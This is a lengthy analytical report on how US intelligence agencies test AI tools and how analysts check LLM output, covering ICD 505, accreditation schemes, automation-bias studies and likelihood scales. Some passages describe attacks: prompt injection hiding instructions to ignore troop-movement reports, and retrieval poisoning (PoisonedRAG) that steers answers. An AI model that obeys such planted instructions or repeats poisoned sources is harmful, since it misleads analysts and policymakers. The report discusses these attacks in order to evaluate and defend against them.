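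Wording changes answers too, so a test should ask the same question in several ways, including the hurried and leading ways people actually ask it. Intelligence agencies also have an unusual problem because some of their source material is meant to deceive them. A foreign service can plant a false story on a news site, hoping a model will repeat it. It can also use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions for a model in a document, such as an instruction to ignore reports of troop movements. The Cipher Brief piece recommends that agencies test for both, as well as for invented citations and misuse of the software tools connected to a model.

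Agencies need to repeat their tests after supplier updates, because a new version could score higher on average by translating better even though it drops more caveats. A commercial model's training data probably included many public tests, which inflates its scores, but it should not have included a set of secret reports with specialists' answers. An agency that kept such a set and tested the model on it after every update would learn more than it could from the supplier's published results.

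### What tests of language models have found

Researchers outside government have measured several of these faults on public material. Developers have since improved on the models tested in 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to current error rates. They are more useful for showing where errors appear and how much results depend on the test.

Overstatement is one of the errors most relevant to intelligence analysis. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original scientific texts. Most of the models made broader claims than the originals, even when asked to be accurate. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. The odds of an overly broad claim were nearly five times as high for LLM summaries as for human-written ones in a direct comparison.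 The equivalent mistake in an intelligence summary would be to turn "two officers in one brigade expect an attack" into "Torvian officers expect an attack".

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu et al., 2025) tested whether the sources cited by seven models supported their answers to 800 medical questions. An LLM graded about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources, and its verdicts matched the consensus of a panel of doctors 88 per cent of the time. GPT-4o with web search did better than most of the models, yet its sources failed to support about 30 per cent of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. The share of answers containing an unsupported statement can be much higher than the share of statements that are unsupported. If a newer model leaves only 5 per cent of statements unsupported,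 and the errors are independent, a summary of twenty statements will still have a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one unsupported statement.

Answering questions about current events is the test task closest to open-source analysis. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries grade more than 3,000 answers from four consumer AI assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31 per cent, and major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated details, in 20 per cent. The broadcasters compete with these assistants for readers, so they have an interest in finding fault with them. An agency's own tool, working from a chosen set of reports, would probably do better than a public assistant searching the web.

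Engineering can make a model's answers more repeatable. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, reports asking one large model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the random element in its word choice switched off. The model gave 80 different answers. They all began with the same words and first differed where some gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and others as "New York City". He traced the variation to the way servers group requests from different users, which slightly alters the arithmetic. After he changed the software, all 1,000 answers matched. An agency that runs a model on its own machines can therefore make its answers exactly repeatable, though the model will run more slowly. This would help an investigator recreate an old answer.

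Even with the software fixed, a model's answers can still vary with the wording of the prompt. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) had five LLMs advise on a fictional military crisis and measured how much the meaning of the advice changed between runs. For most of the models, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could shift the advice more than the randomness in text generation did.

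Estimates of how often chatbots repeat planted falsehoods differ widely. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, audited ten chatbots in March 2025 using 15 false stories spread by Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, and found that they repeated the stories about a third of the time. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, tested four chatbots and found that only 5 per cent of answers repeated Russian disinformation and 8 per cent referred to the sites that carried it. Part of the gap is probably due to the questions, which differed between the studies and in NewsGuard's case included some that deliberately pushed for the false story. Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots mostly cite such sites when few better sources cover a topic. Even if they are right, intelligence agencies have reason for concern, because analysts often work on obscure places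 where few good sources exist.

A determined attacker can be more effective than a website network. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou and colleagues planted five false texts per question in a collection of millions of documents, and a model answering from retrieved passages gave the attackers' chosen answer about 90 per cent of the time. The texts were written to match particular questions, so a foreign service would first have to guess what an analyst might ask, though some questions, such as "Is Torvia preparing to attack?", would be easy to guess.

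The way testers score "I don't know" can reverse the ranking of two systems. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on short factual questions. The older model answered 24 per cent of the questions correctly and 75 per cent incorrectly. The newer one answered 22 per cent correctly and only 26 per cent incorrectly, because it declined to answer about half. A test that counted only correct answers would favour the older model, even though it is the worse choice for an analyst. An agency's test should penalise a confident mistake more heavily than an admission of ignorance.

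### What ICD 505 requires

ICD 505 gives agencies several testing duties but sets no minimum scores. ODNI requires each agency to have a process for approving an AI system for a given use, and to approve the system again before using it for another purpose. An agency that approved a translation tool for Torvian newspapers would need to consider separately whether it suits intercepted phone calls. The directive lets each agency decide what evidence it needs for approval.

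Agencies must keep testing after approval to find unexpected shifts in performance. They can test continuously or at an interval they choose, provided it maintains "necessary performance". The directive does not define that phrase, and an agency that has not decided what performance it needs would struggle to tell when a system falls below it. Users must also receive instructions for reporting on a system's performance, and agencies must respond when it is worse than expected. An analyst who notices that a system dropped a caveat can supply test data with little extra work, if the agency records the complaint in a form testers can use.

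Each agency periodically audits its own systems, and its staff must be able to review and verify the results. Anyone who wants to test a system by attacking it, for example by feeding it poisoned documents, needs prior approval from the agency's chief AI officer. Without that approval, testers can use only honest material, which would not reveal how the system handles deception.

ODNI also ordered a registry of AI models that staff across the community can search, with separate registries for the most sensitive entries. Agencies must register every model once the IC's chief AI officer designates the registry. If entries include test results, an analyst at one agency could learn that another had already found the translation tool unreliable on dialect. But the directive lets the chief AI officer decide what entries contain, and no public document appears to describe what the registry holds.

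An agency must give at least 30 days' notice of an expected change to its AI that could seriously disrupt another agency's work, or notice as soon as practicable if the change is unexpected. The rule would help with supplier updates that an agency knows about. It would not require notice to the rest of the community about an update that slightly worsened one agency's summaries and disrupted nobody else's work.

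ICD 505 does not cover testing a commercial product to decide whether to buy it, as long as the agency does not use the product in operations. This exemption lets agencies try many models quickly. They still have to approve the product they choose for its actual use, but by then they may have signed the contract, which makes it harder to judge the product unsuitable.

NSPM-11 withdrew the 2024 rules on realistic and outside testing of high-impact systems and ordered new test methods.

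### The test methods due on 3 October

The White House assigned the new methods to the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of War, with a deadline of 3 October 2026. The Secretary was to act through the director of the National Security Agency.

No such methods appear to be public as of 7 October. The officials may still have met the 3 October deadline, which was for sending the methods to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director for review. Publication would follow that review, and only "where appropriate". The methods may also be classified, so outsiders may never learn whether they exist or how good they are.

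The memorandum's definitions suggest what the methods should measure. Reliability again means performing as required under given conditions, while robustness means maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones the system's designers did not intend. A summarising tool built for newspapers is robust if it also works on badly scanned letters. For summaries, the main difficulty is deciding what "as required" means. Even with a standard method of counting dropped caveats, somebody has to decide whether one dropped caveat in fifty summaries is acceptable.

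The methods might also focus on security and do little to measure the accuracy of prose. The order specifically mentions "high-security AI systems", the National Security Agency is a main contributor, and one of the two reviewers is the government's senior cyber official. An analyst needs to know both that nobody has tampered with a model and that its summaries are accurate, and these require different tests.

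A place to run the tests may take longer to set up. The White House asked for a roadmap on computing resources within 90 days, and the roadmap should include an AI test range for national security uses. The range depends on funding from Congress. It could spare smaller agencies from building their own collections of test reports, which few of them could afford to do well.

### Accrediting imagery models

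NGA has described its testing scheme, Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM), more openly than other US intelligence agencies have described theirs. GEOINT is short for geospatial intelligence, which draws on satellite imagery and other location data. According to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024), the agency wanted to set a new government standard for assessing how robust and reliable computer vision models are.

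At the launch, NGA (2024) explained that accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness" of a programme's development and test procedures. This is closer to assessing how a model was built and tested than how well it performed. Good procedures make a reported score more believable, which is useful when developers would otherwise each choose their own test. But a developer could follow them fully and accurately report that its detector misses four launchers in ten. NGA has not said publicly whether it would accredit such a model.

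By May 2025 the agency had accredited two models, one from its own Maven programme and one from another intelligence agency. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025) reports that the scheme now had formal evaluation criteria and a standard model card, a short document that typically records what a model is for, how developers trained it and how it performed. The article says the criteria cover accuracy, reliability and security, so reviewers may assess results as well as procedures. Two models in about nine months is a slow start for an agency that, according to its director, sifts millions of machine detections a day, though the pace could equally reflect thorough reviews.

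In 2026 NGA opened the scheme to companies. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* describes a 90-day process to validate companies' algorithms and reports that firms with accredited models could gain an advantage in competing for contracts. That advantage should attract good developers, but it also gives them a reason to tune their models to the accreditation tests, so NGA needs to keep some test images secret and replace them regularly. Ninety days is also too short to see how a detector performs in snow, dust and summer foliage, unless the testers use images from other seasons.

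In *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a page on its website, NGA lists among Maven's achievements improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but it does not publish the models' scores or the human ones. Matching or exceeding human performance is a sensible goal, but an average could hide the cases that matter. A detector might do better than people on ten thousand ordinary trucks because it doesn't tire, but do worse on a single launcher under a new kind of netting.

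### Research on language model weaknesses

No comparable public scheme exists for LLMs in intelligence work, and some of the methods such a scheme would need are still in development. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the intelligence community, has a programme on the subject called BENGAL, for Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations. IARPA's *BENGAL* describes it as a two-year effort beginning in 2026. The research teams come from Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California, and Los Alamos National Laboratory is the testing partner.

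They work on three problems. One is detecting hallucinations, statements that the source material doesn't support, without suppressing good inferences. Another is preventing a model from revealing secrets, including secrets that someone could piece together from several harmless facts. The last is getting reliable information from biased, incomplete or deliberately poisoned sources.

IARPA's *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023), a draft description of the programme, points out that developers can reduce hallucinations by restricting a model to what trusted documents contain. But an analyst also wants conclusions that no document states. The inference that brigades with return trains booked are probably on exercise appears in none of the forty Torvia reports, and a strict filter would delete it along with the invented sentence about medical units, so a useful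 hallucination detector would have to distinguish such inferences from inventions.

Under the draft, each team would propose its own measures and numerical targets, with tests three times a year and an independent team to verify the results. The measures were to be repeatable by others, include a margin of uncertainty, and stay comparable over time. Methods also had to work across different models and versions, which would help when suppliers update their systems. Letting teams choose their own measures suits early research, but it may make results hard to compare across teams.

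Nobody in the programme was to have access to classified data, so the tests have to imitate secret material. An agency would still need to check whether a detector that works on news articles also works on terse intercepts full of code words. The draft also listed a fourth topic, biases in model output, which included using conversations with LLMs to find analysts' blind spots. The current page no longer lists that topic, although the programme's name still includes bias.

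Proposals were due in February 2024. The requirement to work across versions is important partly because the models that prompted the programme were several generations old by the time the two-year effort began. If the teams succeed, agencies will get working prototypes that someone will still have to turn into products.

### The numbers nobody has published

No US intelligence agency appears to have published a pass mark for any analytic use of AI. An agency could set a mark for each use, since a single mark for all of them would make little sense. An analyst sorting newspapers can tolerate many false alarms, while a system that warns of missile launches must miss almost none and cannot raise frequent false alarms. For summaries of secret reports, an agency might require that at least 99 in 100 statements have support in the reports and that no more than one summary in 50 omits a caveat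 that would change the judgement. Anyone who thought these figures too lax could then challenge them. If no mark is set before testing, the official who approves a system can decide after seeing its score that the score was high enough.

Agencies also don't publish error rates for systems in use, and here they have a better reason. If NGA published its detectors' recall by terrain and weather, foreign armies would learn where to hide their launchers. But an agency could publish how many systems it tested in a year, how many it rejected or withdrew, and what kinds of test it used without revealing where its detectors fail. It could also release its test results for machine translation of ordinary foreign newspapers, which would reveal little that an adversary couldn't learn by trying a commercial product.

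Figures on how well an analyst and a system perform together are the scarcest, perhaps even inside agencies, and nobody can work them out from the system's score alone. If the detector with 95 per cent recall raises so many false alarms over fuel trucks that a tired analyst wrongly dismisses one in ten of the real launchers it flags, the two together find only 85.5 per cent of the launchers. With a summary, an analyst who knows the country well might catch most of the model's mistakes, or might read less of the original reporting than before and catch fewer. To find out, an agency would have to give similar cases to analysts with and without the tool and compare their judgements with what the evidence supported.

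## How analysts check AI output, and how often checking fails

Testing cannot find every fault, so agencies rely on analysts to catch the rest. ICD 505 holds personnel accountable for the analysis they derive from AI and requires that they be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" the AI's recommendations and findings when appropriate. But ODNI does not specify how much checking they should do. An analyst who approves a draft without opening a single source report has not obviously broken the review clause, because it requires only that analysts be able to review the output. Their main reason to check is that they are accountable for the result.

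To use it properly, an analyst needs:

- enough time to compare the draft with the evidence, which may mean hours for a draft that took seconds to write;
- access to the underlying reports, including any that the AI system can read but the analyst is not cleared to open;
- enough knowledge of the subject to notice what is wrong or missing;
- confidence that rejecting the output will not count against them.

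ICD 505 helps with access by requiring traceable data. It also requires personnel to understand the appropriate use of each AI system they use, and agency heads to ensure that staff have the necessary AI skills. Those skills do not include subject knowledge, such as how Torvian brigades normally train. The directive sets no minimum time for checking and does not protect an analyst who takes too long over it. Everyone can see the delay when an analyst holds a draft for a day and finds nothing wrong, but few people learn of an error that was caught in a draft.

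CIA leaders are pressing for speed. "We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive," Ratcliffe said in June (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). An agency can only correct its course if somebody notices the mistakes. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital platforms which reward speed gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain, and that the damage rarely appears as an immediate error. If he is right, an agency that only counts errors may miss this damage for years.

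### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose an LLM writes a longer assessment of Torvia containing 40 claims, each with a 2 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 claims are right is 0.98^40, or about 45 per cent, so the draft has about a 55 per cent chance of containing at least one error. The table shows how much an analyst's check would improve the draft.

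| Share of errors the check catches | Average errors left per draft | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 55% |
| 40% | 0.48 | 38% |
| 80% | 0.16 | 15% |
| 95% | 0.04 | 4% |

If tracing each claim to its source takes three minutes, checking all forty claims in the draft takes two hours. An analyst with half an hour can check only ten, which leaves a 45 per cent chance of at least one error among the other thirty. It makes sense to spend the half hour on the claims that the main judgement depends on, such as the one about medical units.

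The calculation assumes that one wrong claim does not make another more likely. In practice errors cluster, because an LLM that confuses two brigades will get every sentence about them wrong. If the 40 claims came in ten groups of four, with each group entirely right or entirely wrong, only 18 per cent of unchecked drafts would contain an error, but each of those drafts would contain at least four.

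It also assumes that every error is equally easy to catch, which matters more once a second person reviews the draft. If a manager also catches 80 per cent of errors, and misses errors independently of the analyst, the chance that an error survives both checks is about 3 per cent. If the manager misses exactly the same errors as the analyst, the chance stays at 15 per cent. They could both miss an error if, for example, they and the LLM all rely on one mistranslated intercept, or all believe that an army moves its ambulances forward only when it expects to fight.

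Omissions, such as the intercept about the trains, do not appear in the calculation at all.

A more accurate model can make analysts worse at catching its errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more over-reliance errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose an upgrade halves a model's error rate to 1 per cent, but analysts, who now seldom find a mistake, catch only 40 per cent of errors instead of 80. The chance of a flawed product then rises from 15 to 21 per cent. These figures are invented to illustrate why an agency should measure its analysts' catch rate again after each upgrade.

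### How often people follow wrong advice

The largest experiment on automation bias in a national security setting tested the general public. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide within seconds whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. Participants practised on five images and then judged ten more. In most rounds they gave an answer, saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change it. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

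Participants with a middling background in AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice, with an estimated chance of 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Some of these changes corrected wrong answers, so the figures are not error rates. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice images right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to accept help. An analyst who has followed Torvia for ten years has much more knowledge to check an AI's answer against.

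Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could confirm the answer by looking closely, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of AI trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. In the trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The rates were probably higher among people who started with the right answer, because those who had already chosen the wrong answer could not switch to it.

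The researchers think military education may explain the gap but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets volunteered, answered three years after the public did, and were much better at the practice task, although the adjusted figures take practice scores into account. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. But the advice was right or wrong at random under every description, so the description could not help cadets judge whether to follow it. This makes the result less reassuring than Kahn and colleagues suggest when they interpret it as well-judged trust. An analyst can make a similar mistake by trusting a model's summary of an intercept because the model did well on newspapers.

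The aircraft task differs from intelligence analysis because every image had a right answer. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article in *Studies in Intelligence*, describes the material analysts work with as incomplete, ambiguous and often contradictory. A wrong judgement about such material may look as reasonable as a right one, which probably makes it harder to reject.

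Studies of professionals using LLMs are closer to intelligence work. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases, along with an LLM's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the others. All 44 had received 20 hours of training in AI. Making a diagnosis from symptoms, history and test results resembles making an intelligence judgement more than identifying an aircraft silhouette does, but the sample was small and the doctors were not treating real patients.

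One task in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) was even more like intelligence work. Management consultants had to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes that changed what the numbers meant. About 84 per cent of those working without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70 per cent of those using GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those who used it after a short introduction to the tool. Current models would probably solve that task, but the result is still relevant to Torvia, where analysts must combine imagery of brigades at the border with a single intercept that changes the assessment of what they are probably doing.

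In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) let people consult an AI assistant on short reasoning puzzles and secretly controlled whether its answers were right. In their first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when its answers were right and lowered it by about 15 when they were wrong. The participants were volunteers without an analyst's training or reasons to be careful, but many did not work out the answers themselves even though they could have.

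Research on working intelligence staff relies mostly on interviews. *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (Dorton and Harper, 2022) reports interviews with intelligence professionals about times they had gained or lost trust in an AI system. The most common reasons were how well the system performed and whether they could understand its output. Such accounts help explain why analysts trust a tool, but they leave out errors the analysts never noticed. No public experiment appears to have measured how often working analysts accept an LLM's mistakes, so nobody outside the agencies can say whether a catch rate of 40 or 80 per cent is more realistic.

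Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and reject sound output. SCSP found in 2024 that agencies held back on generative AI partly because of technical limitations and unclear legal guidance, and partly because they doubted that it added much to a highly trained specialist's work. The best public figure on this error comes from Kahn and colleagues, who report that both cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. The figure is hard to interpret because only about half the trials offered correct advice, so it almost certainly includes people who kept their first answer because it already agreed with the AI's.

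### Which remedies work

Analysts who write down their own view before they see the AI's answer have something to compare it with. A two-line note on what the brigades are probably doing, written before opening the draft, would take a minute or so. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this approach and two other ways of slowing people down in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 participants who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Together the three designs reduced over-reliance more than explaining the AI's advice did, but participants liked them less, and they mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. Judging first also doesn't always work, since everyone in the aircraft experiments did so and some still gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

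Checking claims against documents has better support, provided people read the documents. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness—Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024), Si and colleagues asked 80 people to judge factual claims with help from an LLM's explanation, a search engine's results, or both. People using the explanations were faster than those using search results and about as accurate overall, but they trusted the explanations too much when the explanations were wrong. Both together were no better than the search results alone. This suggests that an analyst should read the exile's report before reading the AI's account of it.

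Links to sources still help. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations made participants rely more on an LLM's answers, whether right or wrong, while adding sources reduced their reliance on the wrong ones. The effort of checking also matters. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's help and found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's answer easier to verify. A tool that opens the exile's report at the sentence about six ambulances makes verification easier, while one that adds a paragraph on why the hospital matters only gives the analyst more to read. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which concluded that the most effective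 designs get users to question and independently verify the output.

A second model can act as a critic of the first. OpenAI researchers tried this on computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024). Their critic found more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and raised fewer false alarms. Code is a favourable case because a programmer can often run it to see whether a reported bug is real, and an analyst has no such test for the Torvia assessment.

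Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 LLMs in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Errors were highly correlated among the larger and more accurate models, even those made by different companies. So an agency that buys a second model as a critic should not multiply the two error rates to estimate how often both will be wrong. It would do better to give the critic a different job, such as searching the forty reports for anything that contradicts the draft.

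Structured techniques were meant to force analysts to take alternatives seriously. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, tested one of them, the analysis of competing hypotheses, without AI. They gave 50 practising analysts a problem with a known statistical answer, and the half who used the technique were no more accurate than the rest. A follow-up paper by Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found mixed evidence that the technique reduces confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits an existing view. The test problem was artificial, and the technique may do more good in a long investigation. But having an LLM fill in the table of hypotheses probably removes whatever benefit there is, because the benefit was supposed to come from the analyst's effort.

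Training is the easiest remedy for agencies to order, but the evidence for it is mixed. The cadets did well after an education that included working with AI. The doctors in Pakistan still made errors after 20 hours of training, and the consultants given a short introduction did worse than those given none. One explanation, based on Horowitz and Kahn's curve, is that people who learn a little about AI become confident before they become careful. Ellison argues in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* that analysts urgently need AI literacy training. What they learn probably matters more than how long they train. A course could have analysts check drafts containing planted errors and then show them which ones they missed. The results would also give the agency its first estimate of the share of errors its analysts catch.

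### Influence that comes before the check

All these remedies apply only once there is a draft or an answer to check. Debora Pfaff, a researcher at the National Intelligence University, argued in June 2026 that generative AI affects the work earlier, when an analyst decides what the problem is and which approaches to consider. Human colleagues also influence these decisions by raising some possibilities and not others. Pfaff thinks AI differs because it can influence the reasoning repeatedly, consistently and at scale, so that it shapes how an analyst's thinking develops as well as single judgements.

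In the Torvia case, an analyst might begin by asking an LLM what could explain two brigades near a border. The LLM suggests an incursion, an exercise, and pressure before the trade talks. The analyst then reads all forty reports, traces every claim, and weighs the three explanations fairly. But the brigades might be there to contain unrest in a Torvian border town, which the LLM did not suggest. Nothing in the draft is false, so checking its claims would not reveal the omission.

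Her argument draws on theories of how people think together with their tools, and she did not test it on analysts. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch and colleagues, 2023) gives it some support. In this experiment, about 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Those given an AI assistant configured to favour one side argued for that side more often and leaned further towards it in a survey afterwards. The effect may be weaker on analysts, who know that others may be trying to influence them, but analysts also use their tools every day, which may strengthen it.

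Pfaff also fears that AI will push analysts towards the most common interpretations, and recommends using several models together with human judgement. The research on shared errors weakens the case for using several models, since they may all suggest the same explanations. An analyst who lists possible explanations before opening any AI tool would at least know which ideas came from the tool. Agencies could also give a hard question to two analysts and let only one use AI at the start.

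### What to delegate

Martin describes an intelligence service as doing for its customers what they cannot do themselves. The same reasoning supports giving AI the millions of intercepts that no team of linguists could listen to. It gives less support to delegating the final judgement, because an experienced analyst can make that without AI.

Besides capacity, an agency has to consider how easily someone can check the result. A linguist can verify one translated sentence in a few minutes. If software has ranked four thousand reports, an analyst can only find the ones it wrongly ranked low by reading some of the low-ranked reports. Nobody can verify a forecast about Torvia on the day it is written. An agency should therefore delegate most freely where checking is easy or an error would do little harm. Where neither is true, as with key judgements, the analyst should do the reasoning before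 AI contributes.

That division of work will last only if people keep the skill to do their part. In *The Impact of Large Language Models on Intelligence*, Dover says the analyst's role is shifting towards finding the machine's errors, and warns of deskilling. Deskilling would undermine that role, because spotting a bad summary of Torvian military reports takes knowledge that analysts used to gain by writing such summaries. Experience made a large difference in a study of radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists scans with ratings that supposedly came from AI. When the rating was wrong, the least experienced gave the right answer in about 20 per cent of cases and the most experienced in about 45 per cent. When the rating was correct, all the groups were right about 80 per cent of the time, so an agency that looked only at cases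 the AI got right would see little difference between a novice and an expert.

Studies outside intelligence also suggest that people who use AI can lose skills or fail to gain them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share in which the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the hospitals may explain part of the fall. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming tool with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 50 per cent on a later quiz, while the others scored 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors,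 the skill a junior analyst most needs for checking AI.

Developers who asked the assistant to explain ideas also learned more than those who had it write the code. A junior analyst could likewise ask an LLM why an exercise and an invasion need different supplies, then write the assessment alone. Pfaff is more worried about the loss of conversation with senior colleagues, through which new analysts learn to think about a problem. A manager who receives a draft with no obvious weaknesses has less reason to discuss it with the author. Agencies could protect these conversations by having new analysts write some products without AI and defend them in person, though managers under pressure to work quickly will find this hard to justify.

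### The case for relying on AI more

Supporters of AI point out that unaided analysts also make mistakes and that nobody can read everything. A draft covering forty reports, with 40 per cent of its errors caught by a human check, may still be more useful to a policymaker than a flawless draft covering five. In *Emergent Intelligence*, Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen expect people to move from collecting and processing data by hand to overseeing AI systems and verifying their outputs. They hope that AI will combine sources that separate teams now handle. Their vision depends on large technical advances, and it relies on people to verify outputs, which the experiments show to be difficult.

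An article in The Cipher Brief argues that AI could make analysis more thorough, because analysts working with it could carry out and record every step, including the alternatives they considered. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns that unless the intelligence community changes, it risks becoming obsolete before it realises. An official who cannot get an answer from an agency in time may well ask a commercial chatbot, and no analyst would check the chatbot's answer.

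The best evidence that AI can catch what people miss comes from medicine. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and had 44 per cent fewer scans to read. The AI system selected the scans that needed two readers and marked suspicious areas. Image analysts do similar work when they search for launchers. Biopsies show which alarms in a screening programme were right, but an intelligence agency may never find out whether an object under camouflage netting was a launcher.

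Results across many fields are less encouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Decision tasks showed losses, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. This is a difficulty for ICD 505, because as models improve, analysts who use their power to reject a finding will more often reject a correct one.

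But in much intelligence work nobody can tell which of the two is better, and average accuracy is not the only concern. An analyst may know things that no report contains, such as the exile's motives. Agencies can also gain much of the benefit by changing the order of work. If the analyst writes the Torvia assessment and an LLM then searches the forty reports for evidence against it, the model may find the trains, and the analyst only has to open one intercept to check the finding. According to The Decoder, the CIA's planned assistants will help verify findings as well as draft assessments, so the same software could support either order.

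## Stating likelihood and confidence when AI was used

After checking an AI-assisted draft, an analyst still has to tell the reader how sure to be of its judgements. ICD 203, the US directive on analytic standards, distinguishes likelihood, which is the chance that an event will happen, from analytic confidence, which is how well the sources and reasoning support that estimate. AI tools produce scores and phrases that resemble statements of both, so analysts may be tempted to copy them.

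### The American and British scales

ODNI requires analysts to take their likelihood terms from one of two sets, which share the same percentages. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) includes the British equivalent, the Probability Yardstick.

| US terms | US range | British term | British range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
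| very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | 25–35% |
| roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| likely, probable | 55–80% | likely or probable | 55–75% |
| very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | highly likely | 80–90% |
| almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

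The American and British scales differ most in the middle. A 42 per cent chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, and no British term covers exactly 50 per cent. The British scale has other gaps too, so an analyst who estimates 77 per cent has to round up or down. An LLM that summarises a British report for an American product could turn "realistic possibility" into "unlikely" or "roughly even chance", and only the British author would know which term matches the original estimate.

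British analysts use words because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 per cent would look too precise. American practice may be looser than the directive, ICD 203. A practitioner who has written and edited thousands of assessments claims in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used its framework, although analysts often write "likely" and "unlikely". If this one person's impression is right, readers often cannot tell whether "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent or something less definite, and an LLM that learns from such products will copy the vagueness.

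### Why confidence is a separate statement

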